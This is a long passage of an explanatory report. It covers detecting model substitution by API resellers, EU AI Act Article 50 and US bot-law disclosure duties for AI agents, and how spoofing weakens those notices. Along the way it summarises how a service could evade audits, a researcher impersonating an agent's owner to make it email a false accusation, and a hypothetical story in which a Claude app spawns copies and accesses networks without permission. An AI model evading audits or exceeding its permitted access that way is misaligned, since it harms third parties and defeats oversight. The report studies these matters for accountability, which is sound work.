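Both methods can only name models on their lists, and an unlisted model might also choose the lion. Yan and colleagues tested this by removing five of the 25 models from the list and allowing the test to return "unknown". They set it to reject about 5% of the models still on the list. It then labelled the missing models "unknown" 89.9% of the time and otherwise gave them another model's name. This is one reason a match, in the words of Zhang and colleagues, "supports but does not prove" which model answered. Another is that a developer can train one model to imitate another closely enough to pass for it.

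### Eleven failed checks

Some of the eleven failures look like plain cheating. Two services sold "GPT-5" with a fingerprint that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged the full official price. Another service's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B.

In four cases, though, the nearest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has less to gain from that swap, and LLMmap may have confused two similar models. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven failures. But the test covered only three advertised models, and GPT-5-mini was not one of them.

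In the study's most alarming result, Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams, through Google's official service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. All three resellers' endpoints passed the fingerprint check, so a swapped model probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the resellers served the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. If so, a footer naming the model would be true even though the agent got most of the MedQA questions wrong.

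The two "GPT-5" endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B lost only 2.22 and 7.78 percentage points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues note that a model of that size should have done much worse. They suggest that a substitute can resemble the advertised model on standard tests, but it seems at least as likely that the fingerprinting misidentified the models or that the services sent different questions to different models.

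The researchers limit their conclusions about substitution to the three services they tested and to late 2025. They don't claim to know what the operators intended. They treat a passed check as a lack of evidence against a service, since a reseller can change its supplier the next day. They tested bare models, so the study doesn't measure how many agents run on substitutes.

### Why not ask the model?

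Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Let *P*spec(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *P*actual(*y* | *x*) the same probability for whatever the service is really running:

*H*₀ (honest): *P*actual(*y* | *x*) = *P*spec(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x*

*H*₁ (substitution): the two differ for at least some prompts

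The auditor sees only a sample of replies, not these probabilities. A good test should rarely flag an honest service, rarely miss a dishonest one and need few queries. It should also work against a service that tries to evade it. Such a service might use a quantised copy of the model, mix real and substitute replies, or recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. It might also withhold data that would help an auditor, such as the probability the model gave to each word.

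Asking the model its name is a weak test because a service can easily recognise the question and route it to the model it claims to use. The service can also dictate the answer through the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

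Even without interference, the answers are too vague to identify the model. Models in the same study usually gave their family and developer, but gave correct details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A cheap model can therefore truthfully give the same answer as a more expensive one from the same family. Models can also be wrong about their developer, as 11 of 41 were in *Just Ask* (2026). Models that reason before they answer may do better. The four tested in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) almost always gave the right family, but none gave its exact name.

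Reading the replies closely doesn't expose a quantised copy either. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised versions, but they were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Word probabilities reveal more, but many services don't supply them, and the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison. The researchers see more promise in attestation by secure hardware, which needs the service's cooperation.

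### Cheats and unusual honest services

The honest hypothesis, as Cai and colleagues state it, is too strict for most honest services to meet. Many add their own system prompt or change settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. These choices change the text even though the model is the same.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often adding a system message causes a test to wrongly report a different model. The study tested five unchanged models with three system messages each, for 15 cases in total. Model equality testing, a widely used text comparison, made this error in 10 cases, and another text-based test did so in eight. For three of the five models, a message consisting of a single space was enough to cause the error in model equality testing. The paper's own method compares which tool a model picks when several would do the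 same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. It made the error in one of the 15 cases, but in a separate experiment it failed to detect a cheaper model that answered half of the requests.

For closed models, an auditor can compare a reseller with the developer's official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this that uses 250 requests for simple choices and costs less than five US cents. The test can show that the two services behave differently, but not whether the cause is a substitute model, a hidden instruction or an added tool.

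*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which a service uses a substitute model for only a small share of its replies. Its test is based on the idea that an honest service's settings shift all of its replies together, while a substitute adds individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.

1. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each reply is under that model. For a reply whose *t*-th token (a word or part of a word) has surprisal *s*ₜ, the score is *z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σ*σ*ₜ². Here *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the average and variance of the surprisal that the model would expect at that point.
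2. The auditor picks the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero on balance. This removes most of the effect of the service's own settings.
3. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many. The threshold comes from running the same procedure on the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, using 200 requests per audit. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each endpoint. They then simulated dishonest services by taking 10% of replies from other models. In 13 of 16 settings, the test detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits. In the other three, it did so in 33%, 42% and 0% of audits. In all three, Qwen3.6-27B stood in for its direct successor, Qwen3.8-27B.

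These are strong results for an audit that takes less than 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing time. But the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude. The team also had to judge honesty from the services' published information and a short technical check, so a service that hid its cheating well could have been among the 26. One service that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so an auditor should ask a flagged service about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

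### Five replies to a hotel

The hotel that deals with Anna's agent might receive five replies, not 200. Suppose that a substitute writes 10% of the agent's replies, chosen at random. The chance that *n* replies include none from the substitute is 0.9ⁿ:

| Replies received | Chance that none comes from the substitute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 44 | 1% |

More often than not, then, the hotel's five replies contain nothing to detect, and even a perfect test would find nothing wrong.

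Real tests are far from perfect at judging single replies. When Mei and colleagues mixed the older Qwen model into a batch of 200 short replies, it wrote about 20 of them. The alarm went off only if more than seven replies looked unusual, and in two thirds of the audits it did not go off. In those audits, most of the substitute's replies must have looked normal. An auditor can learn something from the total number of unusual replies without knowing which ones the substitute wrote, but the hotel has no such total.

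The hotel has a better chance of detecting a substitute model if the same one writes every reply. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified which of six known models wrote the replies with 98% accuracy after a few turns of ordinary conversation. They needed about a thousand labelled conversations for each combination of model and system prompt, and their own software steered the conversation. A hotel clerk has no such data or software, and the agent's model may not be among the six.

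White and colleagues also tried to tell whether two conversations came from the same agent, as the hotel would need to do when "Anna's booking agent" writes again a week later. They report the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a true match above a false one (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. In a separate test on one model, a single turn from each conversation gave at most 0.69, compared with 0.87 for three turns. The method can help an investigator link a series of scams, but it is too unreliable for a clerk deciding whether to charge a card.

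If the agent books through the hotel's website, its clicks and their timing offer another clue to which model it runs on. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) reports using them to tell 14 known models apart, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed and false identifications) of up to 96% for the most recognisable. The method did little better than chance when the same models ran in different agent software, although training it on data from both kinds of software recovered much of the loss. The hotel would need examples of Model X running in the software that Anna's agent uses, and it may not know what that software is.

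The provider of Anna's agent can check more easily, because it can send its supplier as many test questions as it likes. For less than a dollar, it might learn that some of the replies don't come from Model X. That would be a good reason to change supplier, but Anna still wouldn't know which model wrote the message that booked the wrong week.

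## What does the law say people must be told about an agent?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of Anna's agent to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not entitle Anna to know which model wrote a message. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) go further and call on agents to name whoever they act for. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and California's bot law applies only to people who intend to deceive.

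### The duty in Article 50

Article 50(1) covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. Providers must design these systems so that the people concerned are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" (European Commission, *Article 50*). Article 50(5) requires this information to be clear, easy to distinguish from its surroundings and given no later than the first interaction. It must also meet the EU's accessibility rules.

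The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to agents already on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave existing systems extra time, until 2 December, only for a separate duty in Article 50(2) to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. An email from Anna's agent may therefore need both a machine-readable mark and a notice that the hotel's clerk can read.

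Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, so Anna owes the hotel nothing under it, and neither does her employer when it uses the agent for business trips. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* summarises the separate duties of deployers, who must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation and must label deepfakes and some published text. None of these duties would stop an employer from telling an agent to sign its emails "Anna".

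Under the European Commission's guidelines (*Annex to the Communication to the Commission*, 2026), people must receive the information throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. The provider therefore has to plan for customers who deploy its system. A company that modifies somebody else's system and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider.

The provider of a home-made agent is harder to identify. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but according to the guidelines it does not cover the makers of open-source components that aren't themselves AI systems. OpenClaw's developers could argue that a framework is only a component until somebody connects a model to it. The provider would then probably be the person who assembled the working agent, even if that person is a hobbyist. The exemption for personal, non-professional use might not help them, because it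 removes only deployers' obligations.

Providers outside the EU have the same duty if they sell the agent in the EU or if people there use its output. The guidelines make an allowance for incidental or unforeseeable use, but the maker of a hotel-booking agent would struggle to argue that an email to a hotel in Lisbon was unforeseeable.

### Who counts as a person to be informed

According to the European Commission, Article 50(1) applies when an AI system is intended to interact directly with a natural person. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives providers in Slovenia the same test.

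The clerk at the Harbour Hotel meets the test, because the guidelines expressly include people who represent a company. It doesn't matter that the clerk never chose to use the agent. "Interact" means that a two-way exchange is possible, by email or any other channel. One message and one reply are enough, and either side can start. A traditional out-of-office reply doesn't count, because it doesn't involve an AI system.

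Whether the contact is direct depends on what Anna does. If she reads the agent's draft and sends the email herself, the hotel is dealing with Anna and nobody has to mention the AI. If the agent sends the email and Anna only had the chance to stop it, the duty applies. Many agents fall between these two cases and ask their users to press "approve". The guidelines require a human to have "properly reviewed and sent" the text, so clicking without reading probably isn't enough.

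The guidelines exclude calls between machines, including calls between AI agents, if nobody intends the output to reach a person. If Anna's agent books through the hotel's own agent and no employee reads the exchange, nobody at the hotel has to receive a notice. If the hotel's agent passes a question on to the clerk, the guidelines apply, because they also cover agents that reach people through other agents.

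By the same reasoning, Article 50 probably doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a website when no person is at the other end. The agent that visited the telecom carrier while looking like a desktop browser would not have broken Article 50 merely by failing to identify itself to the carrier's servers. A shop in Amazon's position would need some other law to make an agent identify itself.

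### What the guidelines add for agents

The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission now describes them as adopted, and by 5 November its website offered them in 23 languages. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the Act. But the guidelines are likely to influence enforcement, because the EU requires member states to take them into account when implementing penalties.

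The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), highlights the guidelines' wording on agents. Under paragraph 31, agents "must" disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The European Commission's reason is that people need to know where a message came from, who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the consequences.

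Article 50(1) doesn't mention the principal, though the hotel has good reasons to want Anna's name. A provider fined for leaving the name out could argue that the Commission had enforced a duty that lawmakers never enacted. The Commission could reply that Article 50 is partly meant to reduce impersonation and fraud, and that "an AI wrote this" does little to help a hotel that doesn't know whose AI it was. The provider seems to have the better argument on the wording. Requiring the name would also reduce privacy. Anna might want her agent to ask ten hotels for their prices without giving her name to all of them, as a friend could do by phone.

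Paragraph 31 also covers providers that can't know in advance whom their agent will contact, which is often the case. They should build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. An agent that writes to a hotel's general inbox should therefore identify itself as an AI without first checking whether a clerk or a program reads the mail. An agent should also tell its own user that it is an AI at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

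Of the four claims in the agent's email to the hotel, the statute therefore requires one and the guidelines add another:

| Claim | Article 50(1) | The guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is an AI | Required | Required, with advice on how to say it |
| It is the agent that made the earlier booking | Not required | Not required, though they mention identifiers as one form of notice |
| It acts for Anna | Not required | Agents "must" disclose it |
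| It runs on Model X | Not required | Not required |

Neither text requires the agent to prove any of this. Paragraph 36 comes closest, because its examples of suitable notices include agents that disclose their AI identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". A footnote suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets for this. But the other examples include a plain label on an email. A provider whose agent truthfully writes "AI agent acting for Anna" therefore complies with the guidelines, even though a stranger could type the same words.

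Other laws may apply to a false claim about the model. EU consumer law prohibits traders from misleading customers about the main characteristics of a product. A provider that advertised Model X and quietly supplied something cheaper might break that rule, depending on how much the model mattered to customers. The rule would protect Anna, who bought the service, but probably not the hotel.

### Notices that are not enough

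The European Commission lets providers choose the form of the notice, and its examples include an AI label at the top of an agent's email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. Paragraph 38 lists notices that fail when a provider relies on them alone. They might look like this in the case of Anna's agent:

| Insufficient notice | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Terms and conditions, web addresses or documentation | A page on the provider's website explains that the agent is an AI |
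| Machine-readable marks that people can't perceive | Hidden data in the email identifies the text as AI-generated |
| Ambiguous signals | The email is signed "Anna's assistant" |
| General statements not tied to the interaction | The provider's home page states that "our services use AI" |
| Purely technical descriptions | A line reads "This system uses LLMs" |

The display name in the running example, "Anna's booking agent", has the same weakness as "assistant", because a booking agent can be a human. The footer, "An AI assistant running on Model X wrote this message", is better because it identifies the sender as an AI. But the clerk reads it last, perhaps after deciding to charge the card, and a notice doesn't count as clear if people can easily overlook it. A provider would be safer putting the same sentence at the top.

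One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The guidelines also call for reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, long conversations with vulnerable people, and situations where people need to keep control of what an agent does. The agent must also say that it is an AI when someone asks or seems likely to be confused. If the clerk replies "Dear Anna, lovely to hear from you again", the agent should correct the mistake.

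### When no notice is needed

A provider may leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. This standard comes from EU consumer law. The provider has to consider the people likely to encounter the agent as well as those it was designed for, and the European Commission would limit the exception to cases with almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. An agent that writes fluent emails to hotels does not, because people can know that AI agents exist without recognising one when it writes to them.

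The law also exempts AI systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. An undercover AI agent can therefore talk to a suspect without revealing that it is an AI, provided that the law safeguards other people's rights. The duty to disclose still applies if the police use the same system for ordinary enquiries. It also applies to systems through which the public reports crimes, so someone who reports a stolen card to an AI hotline must be told that it is an AI.

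A further exclusion covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Researchers testing whether people can recognise an AI voice would not have to tell participants that the voice is AI, but they would have to give the notice if they also offered the system for another purpose.

### The user, the recipient and the person whose account changes

Anna is entitled to the notice even though she chose the agent herself. If the service is open to the general public, her provider would find it hard to argue under the guidelines that anyone who signs up knows it is an AI, because users may include children and others to whom this is less obvious. Consumer law may also require the provider to tell her about the AI before she subscribes, a duty that applies even when the AI is obvious.

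The clerk who receives the email is entitled to know that an AI sent it. Under the guidelines, the clerk should also learn that the AI acts for Anna. If Anna's employer is the real customer, the employer seems to be the right name to give, since it delegated the authority. The clerk is not entitled to a copy of Anna's instructions or to evidence that she gave any.

The duty to disclose protects people least when an agent changes their account without contacting them. Suppose the hotel's own agent shortens the reservation of another guest, Ben, to make room for Anna. Ben has a strong interest in knowing what happened, but Article 50(1) does not require anyone to tell him that an AI did it, because the agent only edited a database and he never interacted with it.

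That changes if the agent writes to Ben to explain and he can reply, because he is then in a direct exchange with an AI system. It is less clear whether a message from a "no-reply" address counts, because the guidelines include AI actions that prompt a human response, but the person should also be able to send something back to the system. The hotel could avoid the question by having ordinary software send a standard notice of the change. Ben may also have rights under his contract with the hotel or under data-protection law, but those are separate from Article 50.

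### High-risk decisions

Article 26(11) of the AI Act partly fills this gap. Deployers of certain high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, must tell those people that they are "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system", in the European Commission's summary. This duty applies even if the person never interacts with the system.

If Ben applied for a job at the hotel and an agent ranked the candidates, Article 26(11) would require the hotel to tell him so, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Changing a room reservation is not on the list, so the hotel would not owe him this notice as a guest. The hotel can combine the Article 26(11) notice with one under Article 50, but the Article 26(11) notice doesn't have to name the model either.

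Nobody yet has to notify people about the use of an Annex III system under Article 26(11), because the European Union postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an older recruitment agent without giving applicants this notice. Article 50 has no such exemption for older interactive systems, so applicants interviewed by the agent would still have to be told that it is an AI.

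### Complaints and fines

A clerk who suspects that an agent concealed its nature can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office takes over in some cases, including when the same company provides both the agent and its underlying model. A national authority would normally handle a complaint about a travel start-up that uses another company's model.

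For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only above a turnover of €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk a fine of at most €300,000. The July amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. Authorities must also weigh how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

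### Bot laws in the United States

California puts the responsibility on whoever uses the bot, not on the company that built it. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as reproduced by Public.Law, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The rule applies only if the user also means to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the sender is a bot is not liable.

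An agent that signed as "Anna" and asked a Californian hotel for an extra night might well be lawful under this section. Anna may have wanted the clerk to think she was writing, but the request was genuine, so she did not deceive the hotel about its content. The agent may also fall outside the legal definition of a bot, which LegiList's *AB 410* gives as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the activity does not come from a person. If the agent works from Anna's own mailbox, the account might not qualify, because she also uses it to write to friends.

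The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have brought the state's rules closer to the EU's. According to BillTrack50's *CA AB410*, it would have required bots to disclose at first contact what they are and to answer questions about their identity truthfully. A committee held the bill on 29 August 2025.

Laws in two other states depend less on the user's intent. Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this when the consumer clearly asks. In some high-risk interactions, members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked. Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they give a clear notice. Both laws protect consumers from businesses, so they could help Anna if the hotel's agent wrote to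 her, but not the clerk who receives a message from her agent.

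## Why does spoofing make these duties hard to fulfil?

The provider of Anna's agent can still put a truthful notice on every message despite spoofing, but a stranger can copy that notice. The hotel therefore learns less from it, and if something goes wrong, an authority may be unable to establish whose agent sent the message.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger argument that if an attacker can spoof an agent's identity, the duty to inform people becomes "structurally undeliverable".

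### The argument step by step

The argument takes up only a few sentences in a long compliance guide for providers. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people who interact with an AI system are told so.
2. An agent affects many people besides its user, such as those who receive its emails, read its posts or find that it has changed their accounts. The duty extends to all of them.
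3. An attacker can spoof an agent's identity.
4. The people affected therefore cannot tell which system they are dealing with.
5. People who cannot tell which system they are dealing with have not been properly informed.
6. The provider therefore cannot deliver what the duty requires.

Nannini and colleagues don't state the fifth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. They also don't define "structurally". The natural reading is that the fault lies in how agents communicate, so no provider can fix it by being more careful.

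The second step is too broad. The paper appeared in April 2026, three months before the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which limit the duty to people who have a direct exchange with the system. Ben, the guest whose reservation an agent shortens in a database, is therefore not owed a notice under Article 50(1). The argument still holds without his case, because the clerk who reads the agent's email is clearly owed one.

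The fourth step needs more support, because people may still be able to tell which system they face even if an attacker can spoof its identity. Shops accept banknotes, which can be forged, because forgeries are rare and there are ways to check. How far the clerk can rely on a notice likewise depends on how rare spoofing is and what ways there are to check for it.

Nannini and colleagues cite research on prompt injection to show that the problem is not an edge case. Prompt injection is a real danger, but it doesn't support the fourth step, because a hijacked agent is still the same system.

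### Which claims each attack undermines

Of the four claims in the email to the hotel, different attacks make different ones unreliable.

| Attack | It is an AI | It is the named agent | It acts for the named principal | It runs on the named model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger copies the agent's name | Unreliable, because a person or a simple script may be using the name | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
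| A stranger publishes a false Agent Card | Unreliable, for the same reason | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable, if the card names a model |
| A thief uses the agent's credential | Unreliable, for the same reason | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| A stranger poses as Anna to her agent | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unreliable | Unaffected |
| One operator runs many agents and passes them off as independent | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unreliable | Unaffected |
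| A supplier swaps the model | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unreliable |
| The agent passes as Anna herself | Missing or false | Missing | May be true | Missing |

Five of the seven attacks undermine the claim to act for Anna, making it the most vulnerable. Article 50(1) requires only the claim that the sender is an AI, which is less vulnerable. When a stranger copies the agent's name, that claim is false only if the stranger isn't using an AI.

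The table doesn't show how common the attacks are. For example, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found almost no malicious cards, but nearly half of the resale endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested failed a check of the model's identity.

### What a copied notice is worth

An impostor can easily copy a genuine agent's notice word for word, so the value of a notice depends on what share of the messages carrying it are genuine.

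Let *s* be the number of false uses of a notice for each genuine one. The share of notices that are true is then:

1 / (1 + *s*)

Suppose the hotel receives 100 genuine messages from booking agents in a month and 150 from impostors that use the same notice. Then *s* is 1.5, and 40% of the notices are true.

Now suppose the hotel also runs a check that a share *g* of genuine agents and a share *q* of impostors pass. Among the messages that pass, the share that are genuine is:

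*g* / (*g* + *sq*)

If 99% of genuine agents and 1% of impostors pass the check, then out of 100 genuine messages and 150 false ones, 99 genuine messages and an average of 1.5 false ones get through. About 98.5% of the messages that pass are therefore genuine. All of this improvement comes from the check, since the notice is the same as before.

The ratio of 1.5 is only an illustration, not an estimate of how often notices are false, because it compares fake visits in the marketplace attack that Pogorelec described with genuine visits across many sites.

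Real ratios can be far lower. DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, reports that PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, yet only about 2.4% of requests under that name were false. Meta's crawler had more forgeries, 16.4 million, but they were a smaller share of its traffic. The ratio in one place can also be far higher than the average, as it was at the marketplace under attack.

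| False uses for each genuine use | Notice true, without a check | Notice true, after passing the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (close to DataDome's figure for PerplexityBot) | 97.6% | 99.97% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 99 | 1% | 50% |

How sure the hotel needs to be depends on what the agent wants. Suppose the hotel earns €20 from an extra night but loses €150 if the request is fraudulent. It should charge the card only if the chance that the request is genuine exceeds 150/170, or about 88%. An unchecked notice meets that threshold only in the first row of the table. If the agent only asks whether there are rooms free in June, the hotel loses almost nothing by answering an impostor.

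### When few agents can prove anything

The 99% pass rate holds only if nearly every genuine agent can take the check, which is far from true today. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that agents gave no verified disclosure of their identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions that Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, observed between July and September.

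Suppose that only the remaining 2.3% of genuine agents could pass the hotel's check, and that 1% of impostors also passed. Out of 1,000 genuine messages and 1,500 false ones, 23 genuine and 15 false messages would pass, so only 61% of the messages that passed would be genuine. The other 977 genuine and 1,485 false messages would fail. A message that failed would still have a 39.7% chance of being genuine, compared with 40% before the check, so the hotel would learn almost nothing from a failure. If it rejected every message that failed, it would turn away nearly all its honest customers.

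Arkose's figure doesn't quite fit this use, because it covers sessions on websites and includes agents that never claimed to be agents. Muse, Meta's personal agent, for example, appears to websites as a Chrome browser. Its sessions rose more than thirtyfold in September.

For the same reason, a missing notice is poor evidence either that a person is at the other end or that there is bad intent. Lagonsin reports that another agent, Instinct, used techniques common among attackers, which made 96.8% of its sessions look like a medium or high risk. Arkose linked no sessions from Instinct or Muse to an attack.

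The assumption that only 1% of impostors pass may also be optimistic. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test by Resemble AI of its own detector and six other tools. The company reported that its product flagged at least 98.8% of the disguised agents and the other tools 3.1% to 14.8%, but it gave no sample size. Spotting an agent that pretends to be a person is also a different task from spotting an impostor that uses an agent's name. Still, the test suggests that a good check can't be taken for granted. A check that let 85% of impostors through would raise the 40% in the example to only about 44%.

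### When an operator disowns its agent

A notice that anyone can copy also lets a real operator blame an impostor for its own agent's mistakes. If Anna's agent books the wrong week, her provider can tell the hotel that a stranger must have sent the request. With 1.5 false notices for every genuine one, strangers would have sent 60% of the messages carrying the notice, so the hotel could not simply dismiss the provider's claim.

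*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets his Claude app speed up his home internet. The app starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and sends out a group of small open-source Qwen agents, which consult a network-mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his home network has been using nearby access points without permission, including a defence contractor's.

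The one apparent lead in the records is an AI that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" and authorised one of the proposed routes, but nobody admits to running it. MeshBoost maintains that its AIs only pass on data from users, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

Arbel and colleagues write that it would be naive to conclude from the name that Anthropic told its model to break into networks. A user is more likely to be responsible, but the agent seems to have received instructions from both the man's Alexa device and MeshBoost. They also offer a version in which a criminal used GPT-7 to direct fifteen Qwen agents, which lured an innocent Claude into a trap. The name in the log fits all of these explanations. Even if accurate, it identifies at most a model and a version, and the investigators need to know who was in charge.

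The incentive in this invented story is realistic. Anyone who makes or uses agents risks liability for what the agents do, so even careful operators have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. A dishonest operator can also start a new agent far more easily than steal a person's identity or set up a shell company.

Arbel and colleagues call tying an AI's actions to a responsible human "thin" identification. "Thick" identification means telling AI agents apart by their goals, which matters if the law is to punish or reward them directly. For thin identification, they propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. Legally, the A-corp acts only when an AI presents its digital certificate, and every certified action can be traced to the owners.

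This would work well for contracts, because a hotel could refuse any booking without a certificate. It would work less well for the break-in in the story, because the defence contractor never had a chance to ask for a certificate and an AI planning to trespass would have no reason to show one. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to need A-corps to hold money and computing power, which would give the law some leverage over them. That depends on making it hard for an AI to get either without an A-corp.

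Existing law blocks one way of disowning an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and lost. But everyone in that case agreed that the chatbot was the airline's. If an operator instead denies sending a message, the other side needs evidence to answer it. The hotel might find some in its payment records or Anna's account history, but the most useful logs probably belong to the provider that is denying responsibility.

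### The experiment spoofed an owner

Nannini and colleagues base their claim about spoofing on an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which an outsider deceived an agent, Ash, by taking its owner's display name. Anyone who later wrote to Ash still reached the real Ash, so the experiment does not show that outsiders could not tell which system they were dealing with.

This criticism of the citation is fair, but better evidence supports the same premise. Password thieves have used a popular agent's name on a marketplace, and somebody published a fake Postmark server that agents used to send email. A researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash also got it to email a false accusation to outsiders.

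There is less evidence about the situation that Article 50(1) mainly covers, in which a person reads a message. Most of the documented impostors deceived websites or other software. An attacker can clearly copy an agent's notice in an email, but the calculation above depends heavily on how often this happens, and the figures from web traffic are not enough to establish that.

### A provider answers only for its own agent

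The duty in Article 50(1) concerns how providers design their systems. If Anna's agent identifies itself clearly in every email, its provider has met this duty, even if strangers send emails with the same wording. Similarly, a bank still identifies itself in its own letters when fraudsters copy its letterhead.

The Act requires that people be "informed" that they are interacting with an AI, and a provider can inform people without being able to make them believe it. William Fry, a law firm, instead summarises the duty as developing systems so that people "are aware" that they are interacting with an AI. Nannini and colleagues would have a stronger case if that were the legal test, because a clerk who has learned to distrust every notice may not be aware of dealing with an AI even after being told.

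A defender of the argument could reply that lawmakers wanted labels so that people would know what they were dealing with, and a notice that the clerk has good reason to doubt does not achieve that. This is a serious criticism of the law, but it doesn't show that a provider is unable to comply, and "undeliverable" is wrong as a statement about legal compliance.

### A fake agent can be honest about being an AI

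Suppose a fraudster's agent writes to the hotel as "AI agent acting for Anna". The claim to act for Anna is false, but the message does disclose that the sender is an AI, which is all that Article 50(1) requires. Nannini and colleagues complain that people cannot tell which system they are interacting with, but the Act requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The unstated fifth step in their argument obscures this difference.

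*Disclosure By Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI's identity from its role. A chatbot playing a maths tutor can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it is one, but it can never truthfully say that it is human. The paper proposes that models should always admit to being an AI when someone asks directly, whatever role they are playing. A model built this way would admit it even when a fraudster is using it.

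This defence of the notice has two weaknesses. First, a person can type the same footer, and a rule about how models behave has no effect on a person. More importantly, a system can become a maths tutor just by teaching maths, but it becomes Anna's agent only if she authorises it. The hotel could lose money if the sender falsely claims to act for Anna, but it may not care much whether an AI or a human assistant typed the request.

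The objection therefore defeats the argument as applied to Article 50(1), but not as applied to the European Commission's guidelines, which say that agents "must" also name whoever they act for. This additional information is more useful, but it is also what impostors are most likely to falsify.

### Email and websites had the same weakness

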